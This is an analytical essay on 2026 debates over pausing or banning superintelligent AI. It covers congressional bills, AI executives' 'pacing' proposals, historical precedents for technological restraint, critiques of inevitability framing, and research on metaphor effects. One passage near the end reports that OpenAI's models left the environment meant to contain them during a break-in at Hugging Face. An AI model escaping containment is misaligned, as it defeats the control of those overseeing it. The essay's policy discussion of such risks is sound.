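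Some AI company employees did support a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's backers. The Statement on Superintelligence drew signatories from a broader public than a letter by company employees could. They ranged from Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, to Prince Harry.

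"Pacing the Frontier" gave up any threshold, deadline or promise to stop in return for executives' support. Amodei's September essay was more specific, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the 2023 pause would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. That is a fair point about laboratory work, but governments could have used the time to build ways of checking a slowdown, which "Pacing the Frontier" was still calling for three years later.

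Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked for laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Casar says his bill would halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Grace would count both proposals as slowing down, because each would use the law to stop at least one kind of work. Casar's bill would make developers stop until a regulator had rules in place, while Amodei's plan would let them continue within limits.

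In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. A pause that bound everyone would address only the first. In February he had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, but slowing down falls short of an indefinite pause. He may therefore oppose a pause more because he thinks it undesirable than because he thinks it infeasible.

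In the press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, Sanders rejected milder language, saying that someone speeding towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" and not merely ease off the accelerator. His office complained that companies had talked about pausing without taking "meaningful steps", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. OpenAI had by then paused some training, however. The word "pace" can also be part of a firm demand. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws told all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

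### Where to set a limit

A plan to stop AI development at some point has to define that point. OpenAI's Pachocki proposes defining it by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as logarithms, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to solve open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.69 would give it about 50%.

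Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as developers learned to train models more efficiently. Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. A model can do much more when it reasons step by step before answering, without any change in its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. Developers also use different test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which rivals can't see. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that he didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he also left open who would check compliance.

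Sanders and Casar use two definitions. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill's pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is also the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet released. Read strictly, this rule would also stop a developer from using further training to remove a dangerous behavior from a model already on sale.

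The permanent ban is defined more vaguely. According to the sponsors' summary, it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some models on sale today already qualify. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability that testers can only estimate from safer experiments. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so courts would probably demand a more exact definition.

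The bills were still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and they lapse in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them. The politics will be more favourable by then, with new Democratic majorities that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes bipartisan interest in ideas that include banning superintelligence. But Trump opposes broad restrictions, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the bills still look unlikely to become law soon. Even so, Congress now has bills on a subject that Grace called almost taboo in 2022, although the incidents of 2026 may have contributed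 more to this than any essay.

### Technologies that people have held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the American government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed most of them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

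The full halt therefore lasted about seven months. It worked because few laboratories had the technique, most of them depended on public grants, and researchers could switch to weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. AI companies fund their own research, have competitors and shareholders to consider, and have no agreed equivalent of the weakened bacteria. Asilomar is a good precedent for stopping until a specific precaution is ready, as Pachocki proposes, but a poor one for a permanent ban.

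States agreed the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998, and no army is known to have fielded such lasers on a large scale since. The Red Cross had campaigned against the weapons, and many soldiers found them repellent. Just as important, armies gave up little, because they could keep lasers for aiming, measuring distance and damaging equipment. Negotiators could define the weapon by its purpose, which they can't do with a general-purpose AI model. The protocol is a better precedent for forbidding one use of AI than for forbidding a level of capability.

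Limits on human cloning are closer to the restraint Grace has in mind. After Scottish scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. No binding global treaty exists, and the United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has shown that a cloned baby has been born. Stigma helped, and so did the high failure rate in animals, which would make an attempt dangerous for mother and child. Grace notes that the norm against altering people holds across very different countries, and that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But a developer of advanced AI could expect far more customers than a cloning clinic would get, and a government might expect military power, which cloning doesn't offer.

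The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people assume, partly because technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook. That is a good reason to distrust the impression that restraint never works, but it doesn't show how often restraint works, because a fair count would also have to include failed attempts and exclude technologies that people abandoned as useless. In all three of these cases, people gave up something narrow or unprofitable, or gave it up only briefly. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are asking for more restraint than people showed in any of these cases.

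### The nuclear comparison

Sanders and Casar liken the prison terms they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent in one respect, because their spread was limited even though states badly wanted them. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, Maas concluded from the nuclear case that shared norms and organised groups of experts can slow a weapon's spread. He also warned that complex military AI systems would remain prone to accidents even with people nominally in control.

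Supporters of the comparison often treat advanced AI chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Both are hard to make. Few states can enrich uranium, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the number of chips needed to train an equally good model keeps falling as developers find better methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore permit stronger models each year, which is presumably why the House bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually.

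Nuclear tests are easy to detect because they shake the ground and can release radioactive traces. A large data centre is also hard to hide, since it can use as much electricity as a city. But owning one is legal, and training runs look much like other computing work, so detecting a banned training run would be much harder for an inspector than finding the data centre.

Verification therefore requires people or instruments inside facilities. Nuclear inspectors measure material, seal containers and install cameras, yet Iraq hid a weapons programme until its defeat in 1991. For AI, governments could register chips and inspect data centres. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do some of this checking inside companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.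 Chips also go missing, and Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, helped supply restricted chips to China.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on civilian use. Most power stations use uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can allow the first and watch for the second. States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still have nuclear power, and the treaty promised them help with it. AI has no such gap, because the same chips, and often the same model, can repair software or attack it. A treaty could allow small models and forbid the largest training runs, but the largest models are the ones frontier companies most want to sell. The nuclear example makes it plausible that governments could supervise a few dozen very large data centres.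 It offers much less support for a permanent ban on superintelligence, particularly if training such a system eventually takes only a modest number of chips.

### Enforcement, concentrated power and lost benefits

An American ban would not bind China. Sanders and Casar would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. The newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei had given the newspaper grounds for suspicion, since he wants tighter chip controls on China alongside cooperation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

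Supporters reply that only a few organisations can train frontier models, and that a rule some developers evade can still slow development. Grace thinks it a bad mental habit to call a regulation worthless because it won't obstruct every dangerous project. This is a good defence of a delay, but a weaker one of a permanent ban on something that might destroy humanity, because one successful violation could be enough. However, chips may pile up during a delay and allow a sudden jump when it ends. A moratorium on data centres would reduce that problem, but would also stop many harmless uses of computing.

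Another objection is that limits would protect whoever is ahead, because start-ups couldn't challenge the leading companies if nobody were allowed to train a stronger model. Amodei presents it as an advantage that developers could pace themselves "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". An agreement between competitors to slow down can also look like a cartel, and he concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Under the Sanders bill, a cabinet department would instead decide which advanced systems companies may develop. This would give officials considerable power over the industry and over its critics' access to tools.

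Supporters of a ban reply that power is already concentrating without one. The AI race favours companies that can spend tens of billions of dollars, and a company that won it might be accountable to nobody. If supporters are right about superintelligence, a ban would prevent a far greater concentration of power than it created. Published criteria and appeals to a court would limit the new department's discretion, but they would do little to help start-ups.

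The objection that slowing AI would delay or forfeit its benefits is harder to answer. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause the day after the midterm elections, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save him (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). One of Grace's own examples shows that caution can do harm. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

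A pause would leave released models available for medical research, and a cure that arrives two years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But a late cure can't help patients who die during the delay, so supporters of a pause have to argue that the danger is large enough to justify those deaths, much as regulators do when they require long trials for a promising drug.

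## The case that the whole debate rests on shared assumptions

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence and the AI executives they oppose usually both assume that somebody will build it fairly soon unless something stops them. Some scholars, many of them in the humanities and social sciences, think people accept this assumption with far too little argument. In their view, people who promise abundance and people who warn of extinction both treat powerful AI as coming and its builders as indispensable. Legislators then argue about how fast a few companies should go and who may use their models, and hardly discuss whether the money and attention should go to something else.

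### The complaint against both camps

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls this the manufacture of inevitability. When executives say nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He notes that forecasters have long put human-level AI a couple of decades away or less, which he thinks suits the companies because it is soon enough to justify huge investment now but far enough away to put off accountability.

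On his account, warnings of extinction help the companies too. If a machine might end humanity, the people who understand it look like its only possible guardians, and complaints about the software that monitors warehouse workers sound petty. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna had made a similar complaint in Scientific American in 2023, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) apply the criticism to their own field in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps they associate with this goal and call for better evidence on the merits of AI tools already in use.

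O'Sullivan also lists options he thinks the debate leaves out. Workers could help decide how software manages them, the public could own some of the computing power, and citizens' assemblies could rule on facial recognition in their cities. Some of this already happens on a small scale. Unions have negotiated clauses on algorithmic management, and Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand run data projects that require collective consent.

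But he also wants developers to prove their systems are safe before deploying them, and he wants international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear human extinction from AI want the same things and did a lot to get such proposals into Congress. So the complaint that other options are never considered applies much better to public ownership of computing than to a ban.

O'Sullivan considers who benefits from the belief in AGI more important than whether AGI is coming. But a claim can benefit the person making it and still be true, and the same applies to companies' warnings about dangerous models and about China. O'Sullivan also traces the spread of the idea to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. This funding may well explain why so many people study extinction, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

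### How two chief executives describe the future

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for the same pattern in two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about a thousand words) and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (about ten thousand). Barkett compared them closely and found four rhetorical operations in both.

The "self-exemption move" is to reject prophecy and then engage in it. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. "Teleological naturalization" presents AI as the next step in history rather than the result of investment decisions, as when Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age". "Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and quickly moving past it. Altman does this when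 he raises job losses and then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

"Implicit indispensability" is harder to demonstrate, because Barkett infers it partly from what the writers leave out. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but the future he describes requires the kind of AI that Anthropic is trying to build. Barkett says that futures with slower development or different institutions in charge "simply do not appear" in Altman's and Amodei's writing, even as options to argue against.

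Two essays are a small sample, but Barkett answers that they belong to the same genre and come from competitors with reason to sound different, so their similarity probably reflects the position the two companies share. However, Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, so a common background could explain much of the similarity. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may have contributed, and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. An optimistic essay by someone with no AI company would be an even better comparison, because it might contain the same four operations.

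A sceptic might also say that Amodei's preface is ordinary hedging. Barkett replies that the preface doesn't narrow the claims that follow it, as hedging would. But later in the essay Amodei discusses five things that limit how much intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett grants that this is a real attempt to set bounds, then argues that it serves to make the predictions look calculated. If admitting a limit counts as a way of seeming credible, perhaps nothing an optimist could write would count against Barkett's reading.

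In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied a larger sample of 75 safety documents from three AI companies. They found that the companies present themselves as responsible stewards and spread responsibility across developers, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. This gives some support to Barkett's claim about indispensability. But they define safety broadly enough to include equal access and inclusion, so a company that writes mainly about technical failures will always seem to have left something out.

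Barkett acknowledges that his method can't show how readers responded. He calls the essays attempts to establish a vision and leaves it to later research to find out whether they succeeded. Because he didn't study readers, his claim that the essays narrow what people can imagine is a hypothesis.

Amodei's later writing is some evidence against the idea that his position compels this kind of essay. He still ran Anthropic in September 2026, when he proposed limits on the speed of AI development, one of the possibilities that Barkett found missing in 2024. But the incidents of that summer may have changed the pressures on him, and he still wanted companies to act first, which fits what Barkett wrote about indispensability.

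Another objection is that both essays are simply what companies tell investors. Barkett thinks this is true but incomplete, because such essays also help make chief executives the people everyone consults about the future. He therefore doubts that disclosure rules would be enough and proposes public forums in which companies would have to present their interests as commercial and answer other groups on equal terms.

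### Whether critics narrow the options too

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) also applied this kind of analysis to the critics. They compared three manifestos, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers study the harm AI does to marginalised people. They examined the future each text describes, its portrayal of society, the role it gives to science, and its view of how much people can change.

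| Manifesto | Where AI is heading | What people should do | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | Extinction, unless governments intervene | Create a worldwide "off switch" for development | Governments acting together |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Abundance, unless regulators get in the way | Build faster | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| DAIR, 2022 | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist | Share power over research and refuse harmful systems | The communities affected |

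Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, including DAIR's, which explicitly rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course. But the word is too strong for MIRI and DAIR, who both say that people can still change the outcome, just as a doctor can say an infection will kill an untreated patient without being a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev's observation that each text allows only one way to a good future is more useful. Someone persuaded by DAIR might dismiss a treaty among governments as quickly as someone persuaded by Andreessen.

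They also claim that some critical scholars consider reform futile, which fits poorly with their remark that the same school favours regulation and influenced the European Union's AI Act. They analysed only one text from each camp, and DAIR's describes how to do research, so it naturally contains little about most policies. They admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would replace all three outlooks with what they call pragmatic governance. Officials would try out rules on a small scale, record the harm that AI actually does, and revise the rules as evidence came in. People harmed by AI would get better ways to complain and obtain redress. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer the charge that this would lead to endless pilot projects by pointing to South Korea's response to Covid-19, when the government acted quickly and kept adjusting its measures.

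The approach depends on mistakes being survivable, which people who fear extinction doubt. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and that nuclear regulators also learned from accidents. They leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. Their alternative therefore also rests on an assumption, although they state it more openly than most.

### What papers on existential risk leave out

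A larger body of evidence on the shared assumptions comes from academic journals. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and anything not mainly about the subject, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, or move from present systems to AGI with little explanation. Some writers tie the danger to machine consciousness without explaining how a machine would become conscious. Numerical forecasts are common, and one paper puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation look like measurement. They were most struck that almost none of the papers discuss the money, chips, data centres and ownership that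 any advanced AI would depend on.

There were exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad questioned whether AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, given physical limits on hardware and the falling productivity of research. Another paper compared uncontrollable AI to the market economy. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a short summary from the University of Fribourg, omits these exceptions and reports "a complete lack of interdisciplinarity".

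The review shows fairly well that many of these papers argue carelessly. It goes further by calling the feared futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. A paper that ignores chip supply may be incomplete, but its conclusion could still be true. And people who work on policy do discuss chips and data centres constantly, because any ban or slowdown would have to control them.

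The review also misses recent evidence. Bareis and colleagues ran their search on 27 September 2024 and published in January 2026, and peer review had already delayed the papers they found. Companies and government institutes usually publish their tests of new models outside journals, so the review covers little of that evidence and none from 2025 or 2026. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss some views, but argue that indexed journals should have the most rigorous arguments. Their approach is reasonable for judging academic writing on the subject, though poorly suited to finding out what current models can do.

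Bareis and colleagues also disagree with Oldenburg and Papyshev about who belongs to which camp. They write that Andreessen's ties to the vice president, JD Vance, helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev, by contrast, treat him as an opponent of that agenda, which fits his manifesto much better. Critics who group accelerationists with people who want a ban can explain why both talk about superintelligence, but not why they support opposite laws.

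### The word "frontier"

The philosopher Gina Helfrich objected to the term "frontier AI" in 2024, and De and colleagues cite her for the argument that such metaphors deflect scrutiny from immediate harms. The frontier image also suggests settling new land before laws apply there, and it tends to leave out the people who already live there.

The term became common very quickly. Nerlich (2023) searched Scopus for it and found only nine results, the earliest a 2019 article by Chinese researchers about medicine. Soon afterwards it was central to the British government's AI Safety Summit, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes. It now matters in legislation too. Many proposed laws would treat the most advanced models differently from all other AI, so legislators have to define where that category begins, as the same institute's *Legal Considerations for Defining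 “Frontier Model”* explains.

If a legislature replaced "frontier" with "most advanced", the law would lose the image of settlers but apply to the same models. Helfrich's worry about immediate harms is therefore more about the category than the word. A program that wrongly rejects tenants can be old and simple, and a law on frontier models would not cover it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replies that frontier laws target mass casualties and enormous financial damage, while separate laws in states such as Colorado and Illinois deal with discrimination. That is a good answer wherever such laws exist and officials enforce them. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the term as useful for the most advanced current models but warns against limiting AI governance to them.

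In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words that have both an everyday meaning and a much narrower technical one. "Alignment" suggests harmony between a machine and human values, but researchers often measure it by how well a model satisfies particular preferences or constraints. A legislator who hears that a model passed an alignment evaluation might think it far safer than the test could establish. LaCroix and colleagues argue that a speaker gains from the impressive meaning and can fall back on the narrow one when challenged, though they don't claim that researchers choose such words to deceive.

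### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a way to discuss AI without assuming that superintelligence is near. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a technology like electricity, which could have large effects without becoming an independent actor. They expect those effects to unfold over decades. They complain that utopian and dystopian writers both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", in a passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan predicts that work "will change yet mostly stay the same".

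They don't dismiss catastrophic risks, but they would respond to them differently. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, and they consider it infeasible for AI. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents. For example, a government worried about AI-assisted hacking could pay water companies to replace insecure software, whoever has the best models. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of measures in the essay:

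- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical skills and policies that defence requires
- steps that would help however AI develops
- steps that make sense only if AI remains under human control

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who fears extinction can make the reverse argument, that preparing only for a normal technology could be disastrous if AI turned out not to be one. The choice then depends on how likely each outcome is and how much each policy would help if its supporters were wrong.

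oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the two are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that they ask too narrow a question, because AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. In the version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the writer calls it a non sequitur to conclude from gradual effects that AI is normal. The same writer thinks their policies may be right anyway, since a country facing an abnormal technology needs strong defences even more. So people can support resilience without agreeing on what AI is.

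"Normal technology" is itself a frame. According to an Aalborg University course page, Denmark could mostly adapt existing rules if AI is normal, but might need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, compares the phrase to a bumper sticker and expects people to misread it. The reviewer points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, although a company could easily quote the title against any new rule.

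*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends the original position. It calls non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes Kapoor's three features of an extraordinary intervention: it tends to restrict activity because of anticipated harms rather than harms that have happened, limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government.

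The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models arguably met all three of these standards for being extraordinary. The Sanders and Casar bill meets the first two, but Congress would have to pass it like any other law.

The follow-up also concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Resilience requires action from far more people than a rule for a few companies does, and the American government is slow even at routine policy. The follow-up warns that policymakers who don't invest now may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. This matters because governments that neglect resilience are then likely to end up with non-proliferation, even if it is the worse policy.

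The events of 2026 give the argument mixed support. In Project Glasswing, flaws were found faster than they were fixed, and more money and staff for the maintainers of the affected software would have helped whether or not Anthropic restricted its model. The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the view of AI as a normal technology, because OpenAI's models left the environment meant to contain them. Supporters of resilience can fairly argue that better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, but every other possible target would need the same protection, while OpenAI could have prevented this attack by containing its own test.

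## Whether wording changes decisions

People on all sides of the dispute over frontier AI choose their words carefully, evidently because they think wording affects what people do. AI company employees who wanted the means to slow development wrote of "pacing" it, and researchers who study the press want journalists to write "open weights" instead of "open source". A sceptic would say that interests and capabilities drive the decisions and that wording does not change them. On that view, a company withholds a model because of what the model can do and how much damage a disaster would cause, then looks for a respectable way to say so.

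The disagreement is partly testable. If wording matters, people given the same facts in different words should sometimes choose differently. Researchers have tested this many times on students and members of the public, but much less often on the ministers and chief executives who make most decisions about frontier AI.

### Five stages at which a metaphor could matter

Matthijs Maas argues in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) that metaphors influence technology policy at five stages. For each stage, the table gives one of his examples and another possible explanation for it.

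| Stage | Maas's example | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Which technologies people develop | Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of people with machines, and Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools for thinking rather than as thinking machines | The state and the army paid for the computers they needed |
| Who studies the effects | The comparison of software code with legal text encouraged legal scholars to study code | Disputes about software were already reaching the courts |
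| What gets onto the agenda | Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines stressed the gruesome injuries | Armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers |
| Which policies seem to fit | Officials who call AI a "product" turn to product-safety law, which doesn't cover risks during development | Extending an existing law is cheaper than writing a new one |
| How courts and legislatures treat it | Artists suing the makers of image generators call them "collage tools", while others compare them to an art inspector who only takes measurements | Judges can ask engineers what the models actually store |

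Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI, including "brain", "black box", "alien", "weapon", "the new electricity" and "frontier", and notes what each would lead a policymaker to emphasise. He doesn't recommend any of them. He thinks an analogy can be more or less suitable for a purpose, but not wrong.

Maas's examples show that metaphors and policies often go together, but it is harder to tell which came first. For over a decade, the American military called the internet "cyberspace" and treated it as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas writes that this framing had strong institutional consequences, including support for the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his point as being that the term helped justify the military's involvement. A word can help justify a decision that officials would have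 made anyway, and a military worried about foreign hackers would probably have wanted a cyber command whatever it called the internet. The term might still have affected who became responsible for defending against them, since "information superhighway", another popular name at the time, suggests public infrastructure under civilian regulators.

### The beast and the virus

Maas warns that a metaphor's influence is not absolute, and cites an experiment on crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what they thought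 Addison should do.

Among students who read a report describing crime as a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Among those whose report described it as a virus, 56% did, and the rest mainly proposed reforms such as better schools or jobs. By psychologists' conventions, this gap of 18 percentage points is between a small and a medium effect. Most students in both groups still favoured enforcement, so the metaphor changed only the size of the majority. When the researchers asked students which part of the report had influenced them, most chose the statistics and only 3% chose the metaphor.

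In a second experiment, with 253 adults recruited online, the two reports differed only in whether they called crime a "beast" or a "virus". In the beast group, 71% favoured enforcement, compared with 54% in the virus group. Many people had asked for more police, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky used another of each person's answers to check whether they wanted police to catch criminals or to prevent crime. After this correction, the figures were 59% and 37%, so only the beast group had a majority for enforcement.

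In one further experiment, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report, and the two groups' answers did not differ. In another, the metaphor came in the report's last sentence instead of its first, and it had no effect on what people wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read afterwards. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own.

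Other researchers then failed to reproduce this result. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, none of which showed an effect of the metaphor. The researchers used the list of policies and added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and a version without later phrases that might reinforce the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". They scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting enforcement measures among their top two choices. The last experiment had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting even a small effect. Its average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version.

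*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) reports that Thibodeau and Boroditsky changed how they classified the answers, reanalysed the data from Steen and colleagues and found the effect after all. Thibodeau and Boroditsky explained the change in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), where they reported that public opinion on crime had shifted, so older assumptions about how people saw each policy were out of date. But a result that appears only after researchers reclassify the answers is weaker evidence than one they predicted under a fixed scheme.

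Christmann and Göhring's study had 115 participants in Germany. They found the effect only when they left out the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to enforcement and reform and used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. When they included the mixed answers, as the original study had, the difference was not statistically significant. They had planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect. Reliably detecting one as small as the original study's would have taken around 250 people, so their study could not settle whether the effect exists.

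A metaphor may therefore influence opinions on crime, but probably by less than 18 points in most settings. In the two experiments where Steen and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading, support for enforcement clearly rose whichever version people read. In the American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15. If opinions on AI respond similarly, an article about AI-assisted hacking might increase support for restrictions regardless of its metaphors, and an editor's decision to run the article could matter more than the writer's choice of words.

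### Reviews of many experiments

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 results from experiments on political metaphors, with 34,783 participants in all. It included dissertations and conference papers because journals tend to favour striking results. On average, metaphors moved beliefs and attitudes in the intended direction.

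The effect was larger for metaphorical concepts than for metaphorical words. A journalist can present an election as a contest without writing "neck and neck", by reporting who is ahead in the polls. Similarly, an article that ranks American and Chinese models by score and counts the months between them presents AI as a race even if it never uses the word. Persuading politicians to stop saying "race" might therefore achieve little if their briefings still consist of such rankings.

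*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) reviewed 138 experiments on all kinds of political framing, not just metaphor. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames. This suggests that framing matters most when people hear only one side, which seldom happens in a public argument about AI but could easily happen inside a company.

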